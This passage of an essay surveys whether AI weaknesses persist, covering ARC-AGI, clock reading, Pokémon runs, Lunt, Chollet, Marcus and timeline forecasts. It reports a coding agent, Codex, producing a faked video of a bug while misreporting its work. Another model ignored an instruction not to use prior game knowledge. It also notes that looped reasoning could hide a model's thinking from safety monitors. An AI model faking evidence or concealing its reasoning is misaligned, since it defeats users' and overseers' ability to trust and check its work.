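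Both theorems prove less than they may seem to. The second shows that a network with the right weights exists, but not that training will find them. The first concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it does not set a point at which any real model must fail. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, the UK AI Security Institute measured how long a task models could manage without written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol could manage tasks that take a person 3.6 minutes, and Astra could manage tasks that take 30.9 minutes.

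Part of that jump might come from a change inside the network. Latent Space describes Astra as "lightly looped", which would mean that it sends the text through some of its layers more than once before producing a word. If the number of loops is fixed, the theorem still applies, with more depth to work with. If it can grow with the difficulty of the question, the model has a way around the limit that leaves nothing on the page. (That worries safety researchers, who read the written reasoning to see what a model is up to.)

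Researchers can test whether this theorem explains a particular failure by letting the model write without a length limit and checking whether it still fails. GPT-5.6 Sol can reason in text and still misreads a third of the clock faces on ClockBench. The one-pass limit therefore can't be the whole explanation for those errors, unless the step that needs more passes is the visual one, which the model has trouble putting into words.

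Another theoretical ceiling comes from the task itself. If a request leaves several answers open, no system can always give the one the user had in mind. This ceiling is higher for formal proofs than for creative writing, which fits the uneven performance of current systems fairly well. But human writers face the same ceiling, so it can't explain why a model does worse than they do.

### Using insights and finding new ones

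Taylor Lunt argued in 2025 that language models can use insights people already have ("shallow thinking") but are basically incapable of finding new ones ("deep thinking"). Shallow thinking can be slow, careful and many steps long, so models' ability to reason in writing does not by itself refute Lunt's argument.

The argument starts with chess, which has at least 10¹²⁰ possible games, perhaps 10⁴⁰ of them without obvious blunders. Nobody can search them all, so good players rely on patterns that earlier players used to rule out bad lines of play. Finding those patterns took humanity centuries. AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind, found its own patterns for the game of Go by playing millions of games against itself over three days. Once it had them, it could play a game well using, by Lunt's estimate, 10 billion to 100 billion times less computing than its training took.

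On this account, new insights came from the training process, and the finished network only applies them. A language model answering a question is likewise only applying what training produced. Lunt grants that a model could in theory learn chess from scratch by writing out practice games and lessons in its notes, but thinks this would be absurdly expensive. Lunt roughly guessed that deep thinking would need at least a million times the power of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model of early 2025. If power grew 2.25 times a year, reaching that level would take about 17 years.

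Lunt points out that most valuable problems seem to get exponentially harder as they grow, but the same is true for brains. If people find insights anyway, the difficulty of the search can't be enough to stop a machine. Lunt's argument therefore also depends on the claim that brains search in a way that language models cannot, which Lunt supports mainly by having personally found the models useless for exploring new ideas.

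Lunt admits that measurement is the larger problem. When a model solves a problem, an observer can't tell whether it had a new idea or adapted one from an obscure part of its training data. A believer in the distinction can always reclassify a success as shallow thinking.

Lunt proposed getting around this by generating random two-player games that have some learnable structure but resemble nothing in the training data, and asking models which player can force a win. At first Lunt saw no point in running the test because it seemed obvious that language models would fail. After a reader suggested a tournament of newly invented board games, Lunt ran a similar experiment comparing simple games with complex ones. The models differed less from one another on the complex games. That fits the claim that newer models had improved mostly at shallow thinking, but it would also happen if the complex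 games were too hard for all of them.

Mathematics now provides stronger evidence against Lunt. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to describe as the use of existing insights, unless new combinations of known ideas don't count as insights. By that standard, much of human mathematics wouldn't count either. Smaller results show how much discovery can cost. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Astra solved two of 68 open problems from a collection of Paul Erdős's problems, with proofs checked in Lean. Attempts cost up to $300 each, and further runs that did not count toward the score cost well over $220,000. Lunt was right that discovery takes expensive search. Search on this scale is already affordable, but it left 66 of the 68 problems unsolved in that test.

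A cleaner test would control the model's training text. In a Hacker News thread started by intenex, other commenters discussed training a model only on text from before 1899 to see whether it could arrive at relativity. One replied that people already train such models, but on far less text, so a failure would prove little. A success would refute Lunt, as would a language model that mastered Lunt's random games from its own notes, with no further training.

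### Chollet's distinction between skill and learning

Chollet's version is the most developed, and unlike Lunt he built a series of tests around it. He distinguishes skill at a task from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A chess program may beat every human and still have no intelligence in this sense, because its developers supplied the skill through programming or enormous amounts of practice. A fair comparison of two learners therefore has to account for what each knew at the start and how much experience each needed.

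Chollet argues in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path* that the focus on ever-larger models led people to mistake memorized skills for general intelligence. He expected progress to come from systems that work out solutions to new problems as a programmer would. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeats his harsher remark that OpenAI set back progress toward AGI "by five to 10 years" by drawing the industry into language models. The article is from October 2026, but he made the remark in 2024, so it is a poor guide to what he thinks now.

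The ARC-AGI tests measure this distinction with puzzles that need little prior knowledge. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Before launching the third version, the foundation expected people to remain more efficient than AI, measured by the number of actions taken, because a model might solve a game but only after much more exploration.

It was wrong about that. In the richer of the two harnesses, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's explanation is that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people.

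Chollet has changed his view of the timing. When the test came out, he predicted it would last about a year, depending on how much companies targeted it, but it lasted six months. A commenter in the Hacker News thread quotes him as saying that progress was "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and that he thinks its speed "will surprise a lot of people". Pixel Magazine reports that he now expects AGI sooner, though it gives no new date. Another commenter fairly objected that the difference between six months and a year is too small to be much of a surprise. If OpenAI did target the test, the speed also partly reflects that effort.

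He has not given up the distinction, and the result is compatible with it. Counting actions measures experience within a game, but not the experience a model brings from training or the computing it uses between moves. Chollet put the cost of running Astra at roughly $360 a game, according to Latent Space's round-up, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted. The foundation also estimated the energy that a tester's brain used, which would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. On that measure people are still far more efficient, although computing costs tend to fall.

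Critics have accused Chollet of moving the goalposts. In 2024, the ARC Prize competition's announcement promised that a solution to the first version of its test would at a minimum open up a new programming paradigm. In January 2025, after OpenAI's o3 model did well on it, Chollet wrote that passing it showed "rather little" about how intelligent a system is. He had a reasonable defense. The first version was a minimal test, so failing it showed a near-total inability to handle unfamiliar problems, while passing it showed only that the ability was above zero. But a series of tests built this way can never confirm that AI has arrived, since each pass leads to a harder test. ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027.

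Chollet offers a practical criterion that avoids this problem. Marcus quotes him as writing that AGI is here when it is "no longer easy to come up with problems" that regular people can solve without training but AI models cannot. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said he had applied the same criterion to cognitive problems there for at least ten years. By this criterion, the difficulty of designing ARC-AGI-4 will be evidence of whether AGI is here, even before any model attempts the test.

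### Did Astra vindicate Marcus?

While playing ARC-AGI-3, Astra kept a symbolic record of objects and rules, which it consulted and updated. This is very nearly what Marcus had been asking for, though the notes were not written in a full programming language. ARC Prize found that the model had invented a compact shorthand for each game. One note recorded the level, the rotation of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms. Another listed three moves in order: "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Others tied each control to its coordinates on the screen.

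He thought so too. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written on the day of the launch, calls it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" after nearly a decade of campaigning for symbolic world models. He accepts that the system is probably a genuine advance. He then says that nobody knows how robust the new ability is, and calls this "THE key question". He expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and the best performance where answers are easy to verify. He labels all of this very tentative. (He also wonders whether Astra can do any of the ten tasks in a bet he made in 2024.)

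Whether Marcus's prediction came true depends on which of his two claims is meant. He has long said that capable AI would need explicit symbolic models, and the best system on these games did use them. He deserves credit for that, since many researchers dismissed the idea. But he also presented symbols as something language models lacked and developers would have to add. If a network trained in the usual way began writing symbolic notes by itself, his opponents were right about how to build such a system.

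Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say whether the company built in a separate symbolic component or the notes came from ordinary training on text and checkable tasks. Marcus complains that little is known about how the system works. His case will be much stronger if there is a symbolic component, but if the notes came from ordinary training, the second claim will have failed, at least for puzzle games.

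Marcus has claimed a win of this kind before. In 2025 he argued that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated neurosymbolic AI because they did better when they could run code. A critic in the discussion thread *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* replied that if letting a model run Python code counts as a win for Marcus, the big AI companies have been "winning" since 2022. Another commenter defended Marcus, saying his point was that leaders in the field had consistently dismissed the need for symbols. Both seem right to some degree, because "neurosymbolic" is broad enough to cover both a hand-built reasoning engine and a chatbot with a calculator.

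Marcus also took the weak reception of an earlier model, GPT-5, as support. In August 2025, his *GPT 5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming* quoted a journalist who said that the disappointing launch had proved him right about the structural flaws of language models. That December, Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reported his view that language models would probably never deliver the promised revolution, though AGI could. A disappointing model and an impressive one can both support his theory if the first lacked symbolic machinery and the second had it. But GPT-5 could also run code, so the theory needs a way to tell in advance which systems have enough of that machinery.

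Marcus's argument about robustness is more useful than the claim of vindication because tests could show it to be wrong. ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and definite goals. To test robustness, researchers could change a rule halfway through a game, add objects that do nothing, or give the model a task with no clear end, and then check whether its notes still match what is happening. If the notes match about as often as a person's would, Marcus will have been wrong about the part of his argument that he now says matters most.

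## The views in between: lasting unevenness and open uncertainty

Developers may fix every weakness that critics have named so far, and people may still keep finding new ones. On this view, a model is good at tasks that its training data covered well or whose results a program could check during training, and unreliable at others. Each new generation is reliable at more tasks, but never at all of them. This pattern could last a long time even if Marcus and LeCun are wrong that language models lack something basic.

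Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, writes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that extending a model's abilities now takes more labor. Early language models got their breadth from the public web, which covers a huge range of topics, but developers have since used nearly all of it. To get a model to talk sensibly about a niche in healthcare, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of text on it, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To get a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments in which it practices a narrow set of tasks. Like Sutskever, Ng thinks people generalize far better than models do, and from much less text and practice.

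Ng still expects rapid progress from piecemeal work and the limited carry-over between tasks, though he dismisses predictions of AGI within a few years as hype. If he is right, models will be best at the tasks developers have worked on most. But this piecemeal work is slow mainly because people do it, and AI agents may take it over.

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, puts more weight on how little AI skills carry over. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), she writes that one skill can often predict similar skills in a person, but not in AI. One of her examples is a word problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. Researchers at Apple added the remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The remark doesn't affect the answer, but all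 the models they tested in 2025 did substantially worse on problems altered this way.

Mitchell suspects that the cause is partly how language models learn, since they passively predict text while people explore the world with bodies and motives of their own. Her view is close to LeCun's, but her point about jobs holds whatever the cause. Companies test AI on separate tasks, whereas most jobs require someone to see how the tasks fit together and to adapt when things change. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists, but Mitchell notes that ten years later there is a shortage of them.

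The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. In a later post, he predicts that AI will take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, and that people will do the essential work in between, which is hard to formalize. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, he says, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. This is good evidence that automating tasks is different from automating a job, though companies have had only a year or so to reorganize around the new tool.

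### A model that fails the easiest puzzles

Researchers rarely know what data a commercial model was trained on, so they can seldom trace an odd failure to its cause. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle. In this puzzle, the player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until the numbers are in order.

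Bhatia invented a language with 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a period meaning "solved". Each sentence begins with 16 symbols that describe the starting board, followed by one symbol for each move, naming the tile that slides, and a period. He drew a million random starting boards, had a conventional algorithm (the "teacher") solve each one, and wrote the solutions as sentences in this language. He then trained a GPT, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, only to predict the next symbol in these sentences. To make it play, Bhatia gives it the 16 symbols of a board and lets it continue the sentence.

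Before training, the model's moves were random and mostly impossible. Afterward, Bhatia tested it on 3,000 random boards that weren't in the training data, and it solved 2,998 of them. It made exactly the moves the teacher would have made on 2,996 of them. It can't have memorized the answers, because the puzzle has about 10.5 trillion (16!/2) possible arrangements, and the training data covered only about one in ten million.

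Then Bhatia gave it a board one move from being solved. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the period. It had given its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so its confidence did not indicate that they were wrong.

The reason is that random boards are almost always well scrambled. Most need at least 30 moves, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million random boards had about a 72% chance (e^(−1/3)) of containing none that close. Bhatia plotted accuracy against difficulty and found that the model was nearly perfect in the range where it had plenty of training data and much worse on easier boards.

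Every solution passes through a board that is one move from the end, so the model had met easy positions a million times, but only after a list of moves. It had never seen one as a starting board, and the training sentences describe the whole board only at the start. Its illegal moves also show that it had not learned a rule for which tiles can slide that works on every board, which a person who learned the puzzle would know first.

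### From a small model to large ones

Bhatia's model differs from a commercial one in two ways that make it more likely to fail. Its training data contained almost no easy cases, whereas the internet is full of easy problems. It also could not produce any intermediate reasoning before a move, because every symbol it produced after the starting board was either a move or the final period.

Large models can reason in text, but they can also write a program to do the searching. *Can your AI solve this HexSum (5, 20) Maze puzzle?* (Math Misery?, September 2026) describes a maze of 90 numbered hexagons. The solver has to cover every hexagon exactly once with a chain of paths, each adding up to 20. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program in C and returned a valid solution, while ChatGPT gave up, perhaps because it ran out of time. *Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver* (Healey,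 November 2026) describes a program that Claude agents wrote under Healey's direction, using about $3,500 of computing. It solves more levels of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, than any other published solver, including 24 that no program had solved before. A search program of this kind would easily solve a board one move from the end.

Bhatia's result is therefore weak evidence that a current large model would fail an easy sliding puzzle. It is much better evidence that a near-perfect score on thousands of new problems from the same source as the training problems doesn't show that a system can solve easier problems from elsewhere. This applies to models of any size, but only tests on large models can show how often they fail this way.

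The Apple study is one such test. Brodsky's *How smart is machine intelligence?* describes a similar result, in which models that gave good directions through New York City failed badly when they had to handle simple detours. Neither test included the best models of late 2026, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for how common it is now.

Weaknesses can also come from the training method, not just from missing examples. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes research on why models that do complex reasoning struggle to multiply larger numbers. A model has to store partial results and use them later, and standard training does not teach it to do so. In such cases, more examples may help less than a different way of training.

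### Why Ege Erdil expects full automation to take until 2040

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AI to master many more tasks soon but to take much longer to master all of them. In the November 2026 debate hosted by Patel, he predicted that by 2027 AI would be able to beat any game on Steam, the online game store, and control robots that do simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. His median date for full automation is 2040.

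Much of the disagreement between Erdil and people with shorter timelines is about whether there will be a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems repeatedly improve AI without more computing power or real-world data. Each improvement would help them find the next, for long enough to make something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doubts that this will happen in the next three years because he thinks there is still too little evidence for it. If the loop stops early, further progress will require more chips and more data. Daniel Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects limitations such as the need for huge amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly" after that.

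Erdil also doubts that AI's success at tasks people find hard is much evidence of its ability at other tasks. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), he notes that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly correlated with its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they did not match people at marking out the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. On this view, if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, we would learn little about how soon AI could run an office.

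Some researchers with much shorter timelines share part of this worry. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Beren Millidge and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman considered why superintelligence might still not have arrived by 2036. As 张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), Millidge said that AI might excel on every benchmark and still fail to cross the gap between simulation and the real world. Schulman said the cycle in which each new model amazes people and then starts to seem dull might repeat more times than expected. He still thinks AI may surpass top human experts at all work done on a computer within three or four years.

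For physical work, cost is a further obstacle. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. But they are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of all job tasks, and if prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Each year, robots have also become able to do about 2% of the physical work that was still beyond them. At that rate, halving the remainder would take about 34 years. Erdil did not rely on these figures, which make 2040 look early for full automation, physical work included, unless robotics speeds up a great deal.

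Erdil has moved toward the optimists. In an earlier interview with Patel, he thought AGI would take another three decades, and 2040 is only 14 years away. Some of that change may come from comparing AGI with full automation, since forecast dates depend heavily on the definition. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can double or triple the median forecast. Full automation is an especially demanding milestone for a system with uneven abilities, because it requires automating even the hardest tasks.

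### Nicholas Carlini's wide error bars

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who was about to join Anthropic, argued in March 2025 that nobody should be confident about how capable language models would become. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025), he said he would not be surprised if they surpassed human experts at most or all economically useful mental work within three to five years. He also would not be surprised if, after five years, they had only become cheaper and better in ordinary ways.

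From about 2018 to 2021 he wrongly thought language models were toys, even after GPT-2 and GPT-3. Physics explains why nobody can reach the moon by building taller towers, but he now argues that no comparable law explains why language models must fail. He says critics instead name a limit and then replace it when models pass it, so he asks them to commit to one in advance. He thought that if a critic wrote down a set of simple tasks and predicted that no model would solve them soon, there was about a 70% chance that models would solve them within a year or two.

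But Carlini didn't think past progress guaranteed more. NASA's share of the US federal budget grew tenfold in the three years from 1958 and fourfold in the next four. It then fell by half within another five years, and the moon landings ended in 1972. Someone who had extended the earlier trend would have expected a base on the moon. Spending on the largest language models had grown in much the same way, from tens of thousands of dollars for GPT-2 to tens of millions five years later. If investors lost patience, some weaknesses could last because nobody paid to fix them. Carlini also suspected that some fundamental obstacle would eventually appear, but had "no earthly idea" what it would be.

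Twenty-one months later, the pessimistic half of his range looks less likely. He said a plateau would show up as more models like GPT-4.5, which was only slightly better than its predecessor. The jump from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 was much larger. His prediction about simple tasks has held up less well on clock reading, where the best model still trailed people a year after ClockBench appeared. However, one miss is compatible with 70% odds, and his two years are not up.

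### Fewer failures, or just new ones?

Amodei and the other optimists expect easy tasks that the best models fail to become scarce. Marcus expects models to keep failing unfamiliar variations until developers add what he thinks is missing. Ng and Mitchell give reasons to expect a steady supply of new easy failures even as models improve overall, each of which disappears soon after someone works on it. Carlini's view instead concerns how much confidence any of these predictions deserves.

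Both predictions allow that people will keep reporting failures on easy tasks, but they differ on how long it takes to find one. Suppose a million people each give a model one odd but easy task a day. If it fails one task in 100, they will find 10,000 failures a day. If a better model fails one in 10,000, they will still find 100 a day, enough to keep examples circulating on social media. But one person looking for a failure would need about 10,000 tries on average instead of 100. Optimists should expect the number of tries to keep rising steeply, while people who expect lasting unevenness should expect it to stay fairly low, at least for kinds of task that developers have not worked on.

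If AI systems improve enough, their remaining failures may stop mattering. Carlini thinks people should not judge a tool by its worst cases, just as he doesn't complain that his calculator is a terrible hammer. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes an agent that was useful despite shocking failures. Luu asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex named several wrong changes, then produced a convincing video that appeared to show the bug but was recorded in a browser environment set up to fake it. Its next answer was correct. Luu writes that a person who did such things would be fired immediately, but the agent had still saved so much time that Luu began using agents more.

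One reply is that failures which are rare in training data may be common in use. Someone drawing random boards once a second would wait about eight thousand years to see one that Bhatia's model failed on, but a curious user might try the solved board first. Another reply is that even a small share of tasks that AI cannot do may leave many jobs needing a person. Suppose that AI cannot do 1% of the kinds of task that jobs involve, and that these are scattered at random. About 63% of jobs made up of 100 kinds of task would then include at least one of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and still need a person.

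Carlini worries that a model might make things up so rarely that companies trust it with important decisions, until one mistake causes a catastrophe. Luu caught the fake video only by trying to reproduce the bug by hand, which people will do less often as agents become more reliable. It also hardly matters how rarely a weak spot comes up by chance when someone is looking for it, as the researchers who beat KataGo were.

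## How long named weaknesses have lasted

The disagreement between optimists and skeptics depends partly on when each weakness was documented, how models and people scored at the time, and how the best models score now. It is reasonable to call a weakness closed when the best model does as well as the average person on the same test. That usually happens some time before the test is saturated.

### Clocks

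Researchers at the University of Edinburgh tested how well AI models read clocks in February 2025, about seven months before ClockBench appeared. They showed seven models 62 pictures of clocks, and the best model, Google's Gemini 2.0, read 22.6% of them correctly, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

ClockBench was harder. Alek Safar made 36 clock designs and set each to five different times, making 180 faces. Some have Roman numerals, mirrored dials or colorful backgrounds, and 37 show impossible times. In September 2025 he tested 11 models from six companies. The Decoder reported that people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3%. Every model failed on 61.7% of the clocks.

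The models' mistakes were also much larger. The median error was three minutes for people, an hour for the best model and about three hours for the weakest, which is also the average error of a random guess on a 12-hour dial. When a model did read the time correctly, it almost always got the follow-up questions right too, such as converting the time to another time zone, so the trouble was in reading the picture rather than in the arithmetic.

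OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised the best score to 50.6% in March 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 66.7% in September. In one year, the gap between the best model and people shrank by about two-thirds, from 76 points to 24.

Both scores in that comparison are inexact. The organizers later re-ran the older models, and most of their scores went up. Gemini 2.5 Pro has 18.9% on a later copy of ClockBench's leaderboard, so the best score rose to about three and a half times its earlier level, rather than five. The September figure may also be too low for today's models. GPT-6 Astra came out two weeks before Illingworth reported that figure, but Astra's predecessor still held first place, which suggests that nobody had tested Astra yet.

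Clock reading did not improve in step with general ability. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led a popular ranking based on people's votes on models' answers, but it read only 8.9% of the clocks correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 15%, and the slightly later GPT-5.4 scored more than three times that. Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% in its ordinary version and 14.4% in the version trained to reason at length. Some companies seem to have improved this skill, either on purpose or through better training on images, and others seem not to have.

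Closely related skills have lagged. In a 2025 study that Stanford HAI describes, researchers trained models on 5,000 artificial clock pictures. The models got better at reading clocks in familiar styles, but not at reading photographs of real clocks or dials with thinner hands. A month after GPT-5.4's result, *Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín et al., 2026) tested models, including a version of GPT-5.4, on videos of industrial gauges with moving needles and concluded that the models were too unreliable for safety-critical monitoring.

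Image generators also still struggle to draw clocks showing a requested time. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked for pictures of three identical clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. With the times written in the request, 20 current models got all three clocks right in 34% of the pictures. Describing the position of each hand in words did not help, but adding a drawing of the correct dial raised the figure to 75%. When the request gave no time, 67% of the pictures had all three clocks at 10:10, the time almost always shown in watch advertisements.

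### Pokémon Red

The Claude models of early 2026 that could barely read a clock also had trouble seeing what was on the screen in *Pokémon Red*, a 1990s Game Boy game that many children have finished. The player explores a map, trains creatures to fight, beats eight gym leaders and then crosses Victory Road, a cave full of puzzles, to reach the final opponents. David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude's attempts in February 2025. The harness gave Claude screenshots, some information from the game's memory, and a place to keep notes.

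Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed roughly 35,000 actions to get near the third gym. Opus 4.5, from late 2025, got much further but was stuck for a long time in two buildings. It reached Silph Co., an office tower, after about 29,000 steps and then spent another 50,000 inside. The player needs a key card from the floor to get through, but Opus 4.5 either missed objects on the floor or treated them as worthless. It later spent 112,000 steps in a mansion where switches open and close barriers, because it kept writing down the wrong positions for them. After about 230,000 steps in all, it was stuck in Victory Road when Opus 4.6 came out and Hershey restarted the game.

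Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in only about 30,000 steps but then spent months there. The player has to push boulders onto switches in the floor, and Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle mainly by pushing a boulder onto every tile it could reach. Viewers disagreed about the cause. Some thought the model couldn't see the switches. Others had watched it describe the odd-looking tile, consider that it might be a switch, and then dismiss it as decoration. If they were right, the failure was partly one of reasoning. The disagreement shows how hard it is to identify a weakness precisely, even when viewers can read the model's reasoning.

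In May 2026 Opus 4.7 finished the game. Better vision was probably the main reason, since the model could see the switches. It also abandoned failed plans sooner than Opus 4.5 had. But Hershey had given it tools that earlier models lacked, for zooming in on part of the screen and for storing screenshots, and had let it press more buttons in one turn. The zoom tool probably mattered little, because Opus 4.7 saw the switches without it. By luck, none of its creatures had learned Dig, a move for escaping caves. Earlier models had used Dig when they were confused, and lost their progress on the puzzles. Nobody has run Opus 4.6 in the newer harness, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

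Opus 4.7 still didn't play like a competent person. In one Victory Road puzzle, its notes and screenshots showed a switch to the left, but it took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left. The weakness Yudkowsky and Soares listed, getting stuck in loops, had improved greatly, though not completely.

Models from other companies had finished a Pokémon game much earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed *Pokémon Blue*, which is nearly identical to *Red*, in May 2025, taking 406 hours and using a harness that gave it far more help. GPT-5 finished a Pokémon game later that year in 6,470 steps. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) argues that such runs can't be compared because they used different games, harnesses and ways of counting steps. This weakness lasted three months if we allow any amount of help, and fifteen if we follow Claude alone.

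Karten and colleagues ran five models in the same harness, in *Pokémon Emerald*, up to the first gym. The average person took 82 minutes, and the fastest model, Gemini 3 Flash, took about 144.

A month after Opus 4.7's success, Anthropic announced that its next model, Claude Fable 5, had finished *FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, from screenshots alone. Anthropic did not publish its code, the number of steps or the cost, so a blogger built a similar harness and described the result in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. Each turn, Fable 5 saw one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. It won the first gym badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. The replication stopped soon afterward, so it supports Anthropic's account of the early game but doesn't test the harder later parts.

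The blogger then read the model's reasoning and found that Fable 5 was relying on what it already knew about the game, although it had been instructed not to. It predicted which creature its rival would choose, and it wrote down an errand 141 turns before the game assigned it. Every large language model has been trained on text about Pokémon, so these runs are better evidence that models can now stay on track through a long task than that they can handle an unfamiliar one.

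GPT-6 Astra reportedly became champion in about 18 hours, less than the roughly 25 hours the blogger gives for an ordinary person. The comparison is rough because the two figures may be for different games, and a first-time player has not read the walkthroughs.

### ARC-AGI, versions 1 to 3

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, one before and one after some change. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per task. ARC Prize (2025) puts the average person's score at 64%, though almost every task was solvable by at least two people on the panel.

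Language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). A program that won a 2020 contest scored about 20% by searching through combinations of handwritten grid operations. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

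The larger run cost about $4,560 a task by ARC Prize's later estimate, compared with about $5 for a person. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public practice tasks, so we don't know how it would have done without that training. Still, more ordinary models soon caught up. Ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are now tied for the top score, 98.5%, on ARC Prize's *Results* page. They may all be failing the same one or two faulty tasks.

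ARC-AGI-2 came out on March 24, 2025. It kept the grids but required more steps, and people take about ten times as long on each task. ARC Prize studied where reasoning models failed and wrote new tasks that target those failures. In some tasks a shape stands for an instruction, and in others several rules interact or the right rule depends on the context. ARC Prize also removed tasks that earlier contest programs had solved by brute-force search. At launch, models without reasoning scored 0%, and ARC Prize estimated that the o3 preview would score about 4%. The average person scored 60%.

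By February 2026, less than eleven months later, several models had scored above 60%, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6%. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November.

Practice probably explains some of this. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test in which the foundation gave Gemini 3 grids of plain numbers, without naming the benchmark or explaining which number meant which color. The model's reasoning used the correct color code anyway. The foundation believes that companies' models had trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, by accident or on purpose. A model can generate such puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that a program confirms are correct, so less of the real test is new to it.

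ARC-AGI-3, which came out on March 25, 2026, replaced the grids with small games. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided numbers, letters and familiar symbols, and they checked that a program written for one game would not help much in another. They also had a program press buttons at random for up to a million steps, to make sure nobody could pass the later levels by luck. The best AI score at launch was 0.26%, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

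The score stayed low until the summer and then rose very fast:

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Best model at launch | 0.26% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because ARC Prize changed its scoring after the launch and Astra's score comes from the richer harness. But Astra's lower score in the plain harness was also above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, so the test lasted a little over five months on either score.

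The weakness has lasted longer outside the leading companies. By mid-November, Google and Anthropic also had models above 97%. But Grok 4.7, which xAI released in September, scored 10%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a smaller Chinese model updated in October, scored 5.8%. Both scored at least 90% on ARC-AGI-1. These two models still have the weakness that the best models had in the first half of the year.

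### Riddles, calendars and older examples

The record for other well-known weaknesses is thinner, and some of the dates are approximate.

**Winograd schemas** are sentences containing a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the test in about 2011. In a 2016 contest the best program scored 58%, when guessing would have given about half. By 2019 the best language models scored about 90%, close to the human score. Researchers had by then built WinoGrande, a larger and harder set that filtered out sentences a model could solve from word associations.

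**Gary Marcus's examples** date from 2020. In one that he published with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, someone pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation of the story, the drinker is dead. According to Scott Alexander, most of the flaws on these early lists were gone by 2022. Marcus chose the examples because the models failed them, so they never provided a score to track over time.

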